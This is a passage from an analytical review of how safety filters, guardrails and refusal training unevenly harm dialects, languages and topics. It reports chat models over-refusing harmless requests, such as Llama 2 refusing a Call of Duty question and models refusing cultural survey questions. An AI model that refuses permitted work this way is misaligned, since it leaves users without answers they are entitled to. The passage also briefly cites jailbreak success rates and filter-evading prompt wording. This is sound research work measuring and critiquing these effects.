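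Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer automated filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 also gave lower average scores to web pages labelled African American English than to pages labelled White-aligned. The same classifier assigned these labels, at the high probabilities where the readers had agreed with it least. When they ran the filters on transcripts of spoken African American English, tweets and hip hop lyrics, 11 of the 16 were most likely to keep the transcripts. Genre, as well as dialect, evidently affects what filters keep, so an audit that uses song lyrics to represent a dialect may overstate the damage to its speakers.

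### Quality filters can reverse the skew

A quality filter is meant to remove badly written or useless pages rather than harmful ones. Developers run it on the same crawl as a safety filter, and it can remove far more text.

GPT-3's quality filter was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Comparing articles within one genre avoids much of the difficulty with lyrics and transcripts. Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas, got higher scores.

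Each effect was modest. Doubling the home values in a school's ZIP code was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, and a school in a fully rural county scored about seven points below one in a fully urban county, other things being equal. Together, the demographic factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter could make a much larger difference. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above pieces about food. Gururangan and colleagues also found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news sites.

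Stranisci and Hardmeier compared safety and quality filters on the same text, an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They matched people's names to Wikidata, a public database, and counted the mentions each filter removed. In their results, "postcolonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in the West.

| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
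|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while both quality filters removed mentions of men more often. If the blocklist and the Reddit-based filter acted independently, a developer who used both would keep about 54% of the mentions of Western men and 64% of those of Western women. An audit of the blocklist alone would correctly find a skew against women, but the finished training set would be skewed against men.

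Some of the blocklist's skew is intended. For example, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the safety filters removed. But a second word list, which targets slurs, often matched the phrase "married to".

### Filters and guardrails on the same sentences

Filters could remove a group's text from the training data, and a guardrail could then block the group's requests. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) checked for this by running four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from about 103,000 English pages in the same Common Crawl snapshot. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences, and another 257,210 from the same pages passed all four filters.

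The filters were the C4 blocklist, the Hatebase list of slurs, the toxicity classifier used to build the Dolma training corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged, grouped by whom or what the sentence mentions. It omits HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% of sentences in every group.

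| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

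The blocklist and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The guardrails agreed with the blocklist more than with any other filter. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama-Guard scored 0.25 with the blocklist and the other two scored about 0.50. This may mean that large models partly reproduce a word list, or that both correctly flag sexual sentences.

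Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove the text. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. They often wanted to keep practical information, such as a sentence about scraping the skin to examine a wart, which the Dolma classifier had flagged.

### Testing the 2026 figures

The rates in the table are much higher than real removal rates, because Stranisci and colleagues computed them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. For a group *g*, the blocklist's true removal rate is

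$$P(\text{blocklist flags}\mid g)=P(\text{any filter flags}\mid g)\times P(\text{blocklist flags}\mid g,\ \text{any filter flags})$$

The table gives only the last factor. If the four filters together flagged 10% of all cisgender mentions and 5% of all transgender ones, the blocklist would remove 4.9% of the cisgender mentions and 3.8% of the transgender ones, reversing the order in the table. The 10% and 5% are invented, and the real gap may well be in the reported direction. For women it probably is, since Stranisci and Hardmeier counted all mentions of named people and also found higher removal for women. The paper gives no such figure for transgender people.

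This choice of sentences also makes the filters' rates depend on each other. If the blocklist accounts for most of the flags in a group, the other filters will tend to account for fewer, which could partly explain Hatebase's lower rate for transgender mentions.

The published rates do not quite fit the description either. If every sentence set off at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates would add up to at least 100% in each group. They add up to 100.9% for transgender mentions but only 77.3% for cisgender mentions, so at least 22.7% of the cisgender sentences seem to have set off no filter. Leaving those sentences out would raise the blocklist's cisgender rate to 62.7% or more, which could narrow the gap with transgender mentions from 28 points to 14.

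Group sizes are harder to check because the paper reports only totals: 47,031 sentences for the transgender and cisgender comparison, 70,925 for gender and 9,975 for all world regions. The percentages allow some rough inferences. HateBERT flagged 0.1% of transgender mentions, which requires at least about 670 sentences, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the large gaps for that group. Other groups seem to be very small, since the figures for Eastern Europe fit a group of 63 sentences and those for gender-nonconforming people fit 55. With 63 sentences, the true rate behind Llama-Guard's 44.4% for Eastern Europe could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 57%.

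Central America must have at least about 450 sentences for its rates of 0.2% and 0.4% to be possible. These sentences probably aren't independent, though 450 would be a reasonable sample if they were. It is hard to believe that 99.3% of varied sentences about seven or so countries, even flagged ones, would contain a word from one mostly sexual list. A few adult sites repeating the same phrase next to a nationality would easily produce this pattern, and hundreds of copies of one advertisement are little better than a single observation. The study's agreement scores account for sentences that share a page, but its confidence intervals on the flag rates don't account for such repetition. Counting the distinct pages and matched words would show whether repetition explains the 99.3% figure. Until then, the figure is poor evidence about how filters treat Central Americans.

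The 88.5% also needs careful interpretation. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the sample has a higher share of hard cases than the flagged text as a whole. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They kept some material that many developers would want to remove, such as an advertisement for "call girls" in Hyderabad. One student explained that sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The percentage therefore combines the filters' mistakes with disagreements about policy. It is also not broken down by identity, so we cannot tell whether the extra flags on transgender people were mistakes more often than the flags on others.

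### A filter that removes more English

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (October 2026) used a different type of filter, which produced an unexpected skew. They wanted to remove training examples that look harmless but make a model less safe. For each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for training assistants, they computed the gradient, the direction in which learning from that example would push the model's weights. They did the same for a set of unsafe responses, then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to the unsafe ones. For one small Qwen model, this reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreaking attack from 47.7% to 37.0%.

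The filter removed English examples more often than others in both multilingual parts of the dataset that Reddy and colleagues analysed. The ratio of removal rates was 1.46 in WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and 1.73 in Aya, where only 6.7% of the examples are in English. Other major languages in WildChat had ratios between 0.26 and 0.65. The paper sometimes defines the ratio relative to the other languages and sometimes relative to the average for all examples, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

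Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive, and the filter may be responding to something other than language. Their example of a removed WildChat conversation is "hi" with a short greeting in reply, while their example of a kept one is a story in Filipino. The filter tends to remove short, direct exchanges, so English will lose more examples if English conversations are more often of that kind. The unsafe responses also come from an English dataset, which might make English examples look more similar to them. Still, a developer who assumed that every filter penalises minority languages would have looked for the damage in the wrong languages.

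A low removal rate can also mean that a filter doesn't work in a language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when testers count only false positives. An audit therefore needs some known harmful text in each language to check that the filter works there.

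### Exposure and loss

Dodge and colleagues concluded that models trained on the filtered text would perform poorly on text from and about minorities. This is plausible, but they did not train models to test it. A removal rate corresponds to *t* in the product *t × h* from the previous section, not to how much a model loses each time.

That loss could be large or small at the same removal rate. If a filter removes 40% of the pages about a common illness, the remaining pages probably repeat most of the same facts, but the same cut to pages about a rare illness may remove some facts altogether. For dialects, other causes of scarcity may matter more than the blocklist. Pages labelled African American English made up only 0.11% of C4 before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% afterward. Deas and colleagues found that the dialect's share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus restricted to educational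 pages, which is about one thirtieth of its share in the general FineWeb corpus.

Web text is a poor substitute for user messages when testing guardrails. Stranisci and colleagues gave each guardrail single sentences from web pages as if a user had sent them, but users rarely send chatbots sentences such as lines from advertisements. The resulting rates can help in choosing which identities to include in a test of harmless requests, but the requests themselves have to come from another source.

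## Matched comparisons across dialects, languages and topics

A matched comparison tests whether a safety intervention produces different outcomes for two versions of the same request, such as one in standard American English and one in Jamaican English. If a guardrail blocks only the Jamaican English version, the subject of the request cannot be the reason.

Without matched texts, it is hard to tell what causes a difference in a classifier's scores. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an older toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. Toxicity scores averaged 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. But the two sets had different authors and topics, and some of the tweets may really have been abusive. Ghimire counted all 20,000 as harmless when calculating false positive rates, so if one set contained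 more insults, correct flags would be counted as false positives and look like bias.

Matching also makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose a tester has *n* harmless requests in two versions. Let *b* be the number that the guardrail flags only in dialect, and *c* the number that it flags only in standard English. Then

$$\text{false positive rate in dialect} - \text{false positive rate in standard English} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

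Requests with the same outcome in both versions cancel out. If the wording made no difference, *b* and *c* would be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, checks whether they differ by more than would be expected by chance.

Matched comparisons suit small groups because researchers create the test cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Their weak point is the dialect version, which another language model usually writes. It should keep the original's meaning while sounding like something a speaker of the dialect would type.

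### Detoxified GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues used four methods to reduce toxic output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One method trained the model further on harmless comments. Another, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation. GeDi combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The last method generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic.

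The researchers then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, on their equivalents in African American English, and on 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities. The identity tweets came from a separate search of Twitter, so this comparison is not matched, and other differences between the sets may explain part of the gap.

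The dialect comparison uses equivalent tweets. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about 3 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of detoxification with GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. Perplexity therefore grew by a factor about 130 times as large on African American English as on White-aligned English.

The figure of 400 describes an extreme setting. At GeDi's default strength the perplexities were nearly infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison. They also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' writing with the original model's. The crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations more on topic than the original's only half as often for African American English prompts as for White-aligned ones. These judgments are closer than perplexity to what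 a user would notice, but they cover only 50 prompts per dialect.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the training labels. All four methods relied on online comments that people had marked as toxic or harmless. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so a model can learn to treat the dialect and words for minority groups as signs of toxicity. This explanation is plausible and would account for the damage appearing under several methods, but they didn't test it directly by repeating the experiment with corrected labels.

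### Image filters and five English dialects

The largest matched study of dialect so far examines filters that check prompts for image generators. Kim and colleagues started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,400 were harmless COCO captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded into detailed image prompts, and 2,216 were harmful prompts from an existing benchmark. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in five dialects, producing 23,080 versions.

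The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each of three filters flagged. NSFW-T is a small open classifier from 2022. LatentGuard, from 2024, measures how close a prompt is to a list of harmful concepts. OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service.

| Version | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
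| Standard American English | 15.58 | 71.62 | 3.79 | 37.27 | 30.01 |
| African American Vernacular English | 32.37 | 88.09 | 8.08 | 52.39 | 26.90 |
| Chicano English | 43.75 | 76.13 | 2.83 | 45.17 | 28.16 |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.29 | 74.06 | 8.62 | 41.92 | 28.52 |
| Indian English | 15.70 | 69.41 | 1.29 | 34.56 | 29.78 |
| Jamaican English | 8.04 | 73.24 | 6.46 | 41.69 | 25.41 |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts almost three times as often in Chicano English as in standard English. Across 2,400 pairs, it flagged 676 more prompts in Chicano English, a difference of 28.17 percentage points.

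The other dialects did not all follow this pattern. Indian English made almost no difference to NSFW-T, and Jamaican English halved its false positive rate. The filter also caught slightly more harmful prompts in Jamaican English, so it separated harmful from harmless prompts better than in standard English. Because the dialects varied so much, the average rise in the false positive rate across all five, 8.7 points, does not describe any of them well.

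Kim and colleagues call LatentGuard's higher flagging rates on harmful dialect prompts "over-flagging". That term seems wrong, because the filter is catching 52% of harmful prompts instead of 37%. The collateral damage is in how often LatentGuard flags harmless prompts, and that rate rose for three dialects and fell for two.

OpenAI's service flagged 0.21% of the harmless prompts in standard English and no more than 0.25% in any dialect, so it showed no sign of collateral damage. But it missed more harmful prompts in dialect, especially in Jamaican English. The same happened in German, where its detection rate fell from 31.9% for the standard language to 24.1% for Bavarian.

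### Dialect or unfamiliar text

A filter might do badly on any unusual text. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts. They adjusted the number of typos in each prompt until the misspelled version was about as far from the original as the dialect version was, as measured by CLIP, the model behind CLIP score.

Typos moved NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point on average, so misspelling cannot account for increases of 17 and 28 points. The results for the other filters are less clear. Typos matched to African American Vernacular English raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 3.09 points, while the dialect itself raised it by 4.29, so most of that increase looks like general trouble with odd text. OpenAI's detection rate fell by 4.60 points in Jamaican English, and typos reproduced 2.79 points of that drop.

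The control is good but imperfect. It equalises CLIP distance, but the filters may represent text differently. Random typos also tend to create non-words, whereas dialect text contains real words with their own associations.

### How far to trust the dialect text

No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts, and some read like caricature. A harmless prompt about a laptop on an unmade bed scored 0.07 for toxicity in standard English and 0.69 in dialect. The dialect version says the bed is "all messed up" and spells "the" as "da", but keeps camera jargon such as "35mm lens" and "film grain", a mix that few people seem likely to type.

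To check that the prompts had kept their meaning, Kim and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into standard English. An automated evaluator judged that 98.5% of the back-translations had the same content as the originals. The lowest figure was 93.2%, for harmless prompts in Chicano English, the dialect with the largest penalty. CLIP also placed these prompts furthest from their originals. Even if all of the remaining 6.8% had changed in meaning, that could not produce a 28-point rise.

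Back-translation cannot detect stereotyped wording, because translating a sentence into standard English removes that wording. The study is therefore strong evidence that NSFW-T reacts to wording, but a poor estimate of how often the filter would block prompts from real speakers of Chicano English. A good estimate would require prompts written by people who speak the dialect.

The age of the filters also matters. NSFW-T flagged nearly one in six harmless prompts in standard English, all about everyday subjects such as animals, food and landscapes. A developer would have reasons to replace such a filter regardless of how it handles dialect. The only commercial system in the study showed no dialect penalty on harmless prompts, and Kim and colleagues had no access to the filters inside products such as Midjourney.

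However, PromptGuard, a newer system published in 2026, did badly. It adds a learned safety phrase to the generator's representation of each prompt. An image counted as over-censored if switching the guardrail on reduced its CLIP similarity to the standard prompt by more than 0.1. This happened for 20.2% of harmless prompts in standard English and 39.7% to 49.8% in the dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image during generation, stayed below 1% for every version of the prompts. Similarity can also drop because the style or layout changed, so these figures measure lost fidelity to the request more than blocked content.

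PromptGuard did a lot of damage even to Indian English, which NSFW-T treated the same as standard English. A developer therefore can't use one filter's results to choose which dialects to test with another filter.

### What balanced training repaired

Kim and colleagues came closer than Xu's team to testing the cause. They trained classifiers of the same type as NSFW-T on their own prompts and varied how many of the training prompts were in dialect. They then looked at 12 groups, made up of the harmful and the harmless prompts in each of the six varieties of English.

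A classifier trained only on standard English averaged 95.0% accuracy, but 68.2% on its worst group. Its false positive rates for dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When each variety supplied one sixth of the training data, accuracy on the worst group rose to 99.95% and the gap in false positive rates disappeared.

Much less dialect data worked nearly as well. When dialects made up 1% of the roughly 4,150 training prompts, or about 40 prompts across five dialects, ordinary training left an average gap of only 0.12 points. With half as many dialect prompts, the gap was 5.2 points.

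At this lowest level, the researchers tried two remedies. Group-balanced sampling draws equal numbers of examples, on average, from all 12 groups for each training batch, so it reuses the few dialect examples many times. It reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points. Adding GroupDRO, a training objective that minimises the loss on the worst group, reduced it to 2.9. Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced sampling provides most of the benefit. But the gap varied so much over ten training runs, with standard deviations of 5.6 to 6.8 points, that even the improvement from 5.2 to 3.0 could be due to chance.

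The near-perfect scores also suggest that the task was easy. The harmless prompts came from expanded COCO captions and the harmful ones from another benchmark, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the source. The same model wrote the dialect versions for training and testing. The experiment supports the conclusion that a classifier trained without dialect examples can fail on dialects even when its average accuracy looks good, and that a few dozen examples can fix this when the test prompts resemble them. It is unclear whether a few dozen would be enough for prompts written by real speakers.

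### Dialects in chat models

Results for chat models are more mixed than those for image filters. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English. The other two models tested almost never refused in either dialect. Most of the refusals cited rules against profiling or judging people, so the developer may have intended some of them.

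*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found fewer refusals when prompts were written in dialect. Gemma 3 12B refused more often when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but this increase almost vanished when the prompt was in African American English instead. The refusal rate on political prompts fell from 8.2% to nearly zero when the instruction was in dialect. This could benefit speakers of these dialects, but it could also mean that the model's safety behaviour engages less on dialect text in general, which would be a failure of protection.

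Any rewording can change a model's answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that paraphrasing an instruction changed refusal rates considerably on some tasks, and that models refused more when the instruction did not insist on an answer. If a tester writes one standard version and one dialect version of each request, the comparison mixes the effects of dialect and rewording. Adding a second standard version, worded differently, would separate the two effects, as typos did for the image filters.

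### Tests that provoke refusals

Matched prompts are of little use if they never trigger the safety behaviour. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals. Researchers have therefore written harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and two collections of these are now the usual tests of over-refusal in chat models.

The older one, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, written by hand with some help from dictionaries and GPT-4. Some use a dangerous word in a safe sense, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Others place the danger in a game or a film, ask for definitions, or ask about historical events. The test also has 200 unsafe questions, most of them made by slightly changing a safe one, so that a model can't get a good overall result by answering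 everything.

With Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts, including one about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private information. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to react to words such as "kill" rather than to the meaning of the whole question.

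OR-Bench used language models to generate its prompts instead of writing them by hand. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence or privacy, then rewrite each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. Cui and colleagues also selected a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

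Neither collection started from real user prompts. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their question types are contrived, such as asking why white grapes should not have children, and that their questions are all short, in English and without any earlier conversation. OR-Bench has more variety, but its prompts can also be unnatural. One asks for help "accessing restricted data in a legal and authorized manner", which sounds more like wording a model produced to get past a filter than a request from a user.

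The hard subset is even less representative because its prompts were selected based on refusals. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of these prompts and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. These figures are useful for comparing the two models near the boundary, but neither is an estimate of how often the model refused its users.

Models may also be right to refuse some of the prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that is about 1,450 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Since models presumably refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, the remaining harmful prompts are likely to be concentrated in that subset.

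The tests are also getting old. Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of XSTest by 2024, according to Cui and colleagues. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new over-refusal prompts, found a weak negative correlation between models' results on its prompts and on XSTest. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still uses both older tests and reports their average as its measure of over-refusal.

These weaknesses matter less in a matched comparison than in an estimate of how many users lose an answer. The comparison only needs harmless prompts that trigger the safety behaviour. A tester can then change the language and see whether the behaviour changes.

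### Safety Cost in six languages

Yoon and colleagues took 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and its hard subset, avoiding XSTest's more contrived types. GPT-4o translated the prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, making 1,800 prompts including the English originals. GPT-5-mini then compared the answers of four safety-trained models with those of their copies without refusal behaviour.

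Their measure, Safety Cost, is the copy's win rate in language *L*:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{copy's answer is more helpful than the safety-trained model's} \mid L)$$

They then subtract the English figure to obtain the extra cost for speakers of that language:

$$\text{Marginal Cost}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means neither version was more helpful overall. The table shows averages across the three sets of prompts.

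| Language | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma-3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 51.9% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 41.4% | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| Korean | 53.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 43.8% |
| Thai | 48.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 45.0% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety interventions consistently cause more collateral damage in other languages than in English. The table supports this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, where the damage is greater in all five other languages than in English. For Llama-3.3 the average difference is only 0.6 points, and for Qwen3 the damage is smaller in every other language than in English.

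For Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, every figure is also below 50%, meaning the judge preferred the safety-trained model's answers overall in all six languages. The collateral damage appears only as a smaller advantage outside English. One likely reason for the judge's preference is that removing the refusals also made the copies slightly worse at everything else. On general ability tests in English, for example, Gemma-3's copy scored 73.2 and the original scored 75.6. The absolute estimates of damage are therefore probably too low. The differences between languages are more trustworthy, as long as the removal harmed the copies about equally in each one.

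The differences held up in several checks. When both a native speaker and the judge model picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time in English, Korean and Chinese. The researchers also compared only pairs of similar length, in case the judge favored longer answers. This narrowed the gap but left most of it, with the average extra damage outside English falling from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

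Counting refusals would have missed much of this damage. Refusals explain most of it on the hard prompts, where Gemma-3 refused 53% in Vietnamese and 22% in English. But on the regular OR-Bench prompts, Gemma-3's refusal rate was only 5 points higher in Korean than in English (6% against 1%), while its Safety Cost was more than 25 points higher (33.0% against 7.5%). Most of that difference came from worse answers. When both versions of a model had answered, a second judge model's explanations most often attributed the preference to more usable detail or broader coverage.

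### Higher cost and weaker protection

Safety training should at least make a model safer for the people affected by its collateral damage. To check this, Yoon and colleagues gave the models harmful prompts in each language and measured how much less often the safety-trained model gave unsafe answers than its copy did. They report that most of the other languages fall into a "double penalty zone", with a smaller safety improvement and more collateral damage than English.

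In their detailed figures, 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language fall in this zone, and several barely qualify. Four are for Gemma-3, where the safety improvement was only one or two points smaller than in English. The percentages imply about 315 test prompts per language, too few to establish such a small difference.

A smaller improvement doesn't always mean weaker protection either. Qwen2.5 in Thai counts as a double penalty, yet the safety-trained model gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of harmful prompts in Thai and 6.7% in English. The improvement was smaller because the copy was already less unsafe in Thai. The rate of unsafe answers after safety training is a better measure of how well speakers are protected.

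Llama-3.3 in Arabic is the most convincing case of a double penalty. It gave unsafe answers to 15.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 7.9% in English, and its Safety Cost was 4.6 points higher. The difference in unsafe answers is too large to be chance. The difference in Safety Cost is less certain because it is based on 300 prompts per language.

Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's low collateral damage outside English to safety behaviour that often fails to start. The Korean results fit this explanation, since collateral damage was 13.6 points lower than in English, but the model gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 6.7% in English. The Thai results fit it less well. Collateral damage was 12.4 points lower than in English, but the rate of unsafe answers was the same.

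Results from the small Qwen3 model that the researchers trained themselves give the explanation some support. Its safety examples were all in English, and its Safety Cost was 57.9% in English but averaged 41.6% in the four other languages they could test. One would expect this gap if safety behaviour learned in English carried over only partly to other languages.

### Refusals by topic

Topics can't be matched the way dialects can, because a question about religion and a question about recipes differ in meaning. Researchers can still hold the format constant and compare how often models refuse across topics. This comparison shows which topics deserve testing, but doesn't show on its own that a refusal was a mistake.

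*SSP-Bench* found that models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, 13.3% of those about sensitive history or politics, and only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. This suggests that a test set built mainly around crime would miss the subjects where over-refusal is most common. Models also differ in which topics they avoid. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 39% of prompts in the sexual category but at least 90% in every other category.

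In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 questions from two large opinion surveys to 26 models for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 47 questions as benign, such as one about the importance of family, and 29 as sensitive, on subjects including religious tolerance, domestic violence and acceptance of LGBTQ+ people. The other 788 fell in between.

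Models that had completed instruction training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The benign questions serve as a baseline because models can refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a model may decline to say how important family is to it because it has no family. The 11.5-point difference therefore estimates the effect of sensitive subjects better than the 23.9% alone.

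Questions about LGBTQ+ people had the highest refusal rate of any topic, at 42%. This figure covers many models, countries and phrasings, but it probably comes from only a few distinct questions, because the 29 sensitive questions span seven topics. The researchers chose the sensitive set themselves. Three language models that were not shown the refusals later rated the sensitivity of all 864 questions, and the quarter they rated most sensitive included all 29.

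Zahraei and colleagues also asked whether the models lacked the knowledge to answer. They scored each answer by its distance from the average survey response in that country:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\text{model's answer} - \text{survey average}|}{\text{range of the answer scale}}$$

When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers just before the refusal. For sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, slightly higher than the 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. The researchers infer that the models still had the knowledge and that safety training had blocked them from expressing it.

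That inference is reasonable, but the difference is small, and the questions models refused differ from the ones they answered. The gap in average scores also did not appear in the wider set of 222 questions that the language models rated most sensitive.

Following one model through its training gives more direct evidence. OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after its first stage of instruction training, 18.6% after the second and 35.7% after the last. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then stayed at 0.667, so it refused nearly four times as often without its answers getting worse. These stages also taught the model things other than safety, so they isolate the effect of safety training less well than a comparison with a copy of the model whose refusals have been removed.

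Whether these refusals are collateral damage depends partly on what the user asked. Some prompts told the model to imagine being a person of a given nationality and answer the survey question. A developer might reasonably not want a model to voice hostility to gay people, even in character. Other prompts asked how an average person from that country would respond, which is a factual question a journalist or student might ask. This phrasing lowered refusals on the sensitive questions and brought the answers closer to the survey averages, but the answers still understated how much people within a country disagree.

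The refusals don't seem necessary for accuracy. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than benign ones, and its answers to the sensitive questions were the most accurate of any model in the study.

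## Models trained on filtered data

To find out how much worse a filter makes a model, researchers train two models that are alike except that one learns from filtered text. For any domain *k*, the damage is

$$d_k = L_k(\text{filtered}) - L_k(\text{unfiltered})$$

where *L* is the model's loss on text from that domain, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Beyond the normal variation between training runs, any difference must come from the filter. The two models usually train on the same number of tokens, so the filtered one sees other text, or repeated text, in place of what it missed. The comparison therefore measures the removal and the replacement together.

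Few teams can afford to train models on filtered data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a computing contract worth $476,000 for the training runs in *Deep Ignorance*, and those runs produced only modest models.

### Medicine removed, biology kept

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous abilities, which their models were too small to have. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and measured loss on three kinds of text: PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv preprints for biology, and papers in fields such as physics and philosophy for distant subjects. Biology served as an early warning, because a filter that removes too much should raise loss there before it raises loss on philosophy.

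Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical. Token filtering keeps the page but prevents the model from learning to predict the medical words in it. It skips those words when updating the weights, and in one variant also replaces them with a placeholder. Using models with 521 million parameters, they varied the classifiers' thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At equal loss on medicine, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology, because document filtering also removed a lot of non-medical text. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical.

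Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. To show that filtering had preserved other abilities, the researchers used MMLU questions in biology, other technical subjects and non-technical subjects. They report no noticeable loss on any of these, although they note in a figure caption that token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores.

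### What loss on biology text can reveal

A model could become less sure of every fact in biology and still choose the same answers on a multiple-choice test. The tests are also small. MMLU's two biology subjects have roughly 450 questions in total, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, though comparing two models question by question would reduce it.

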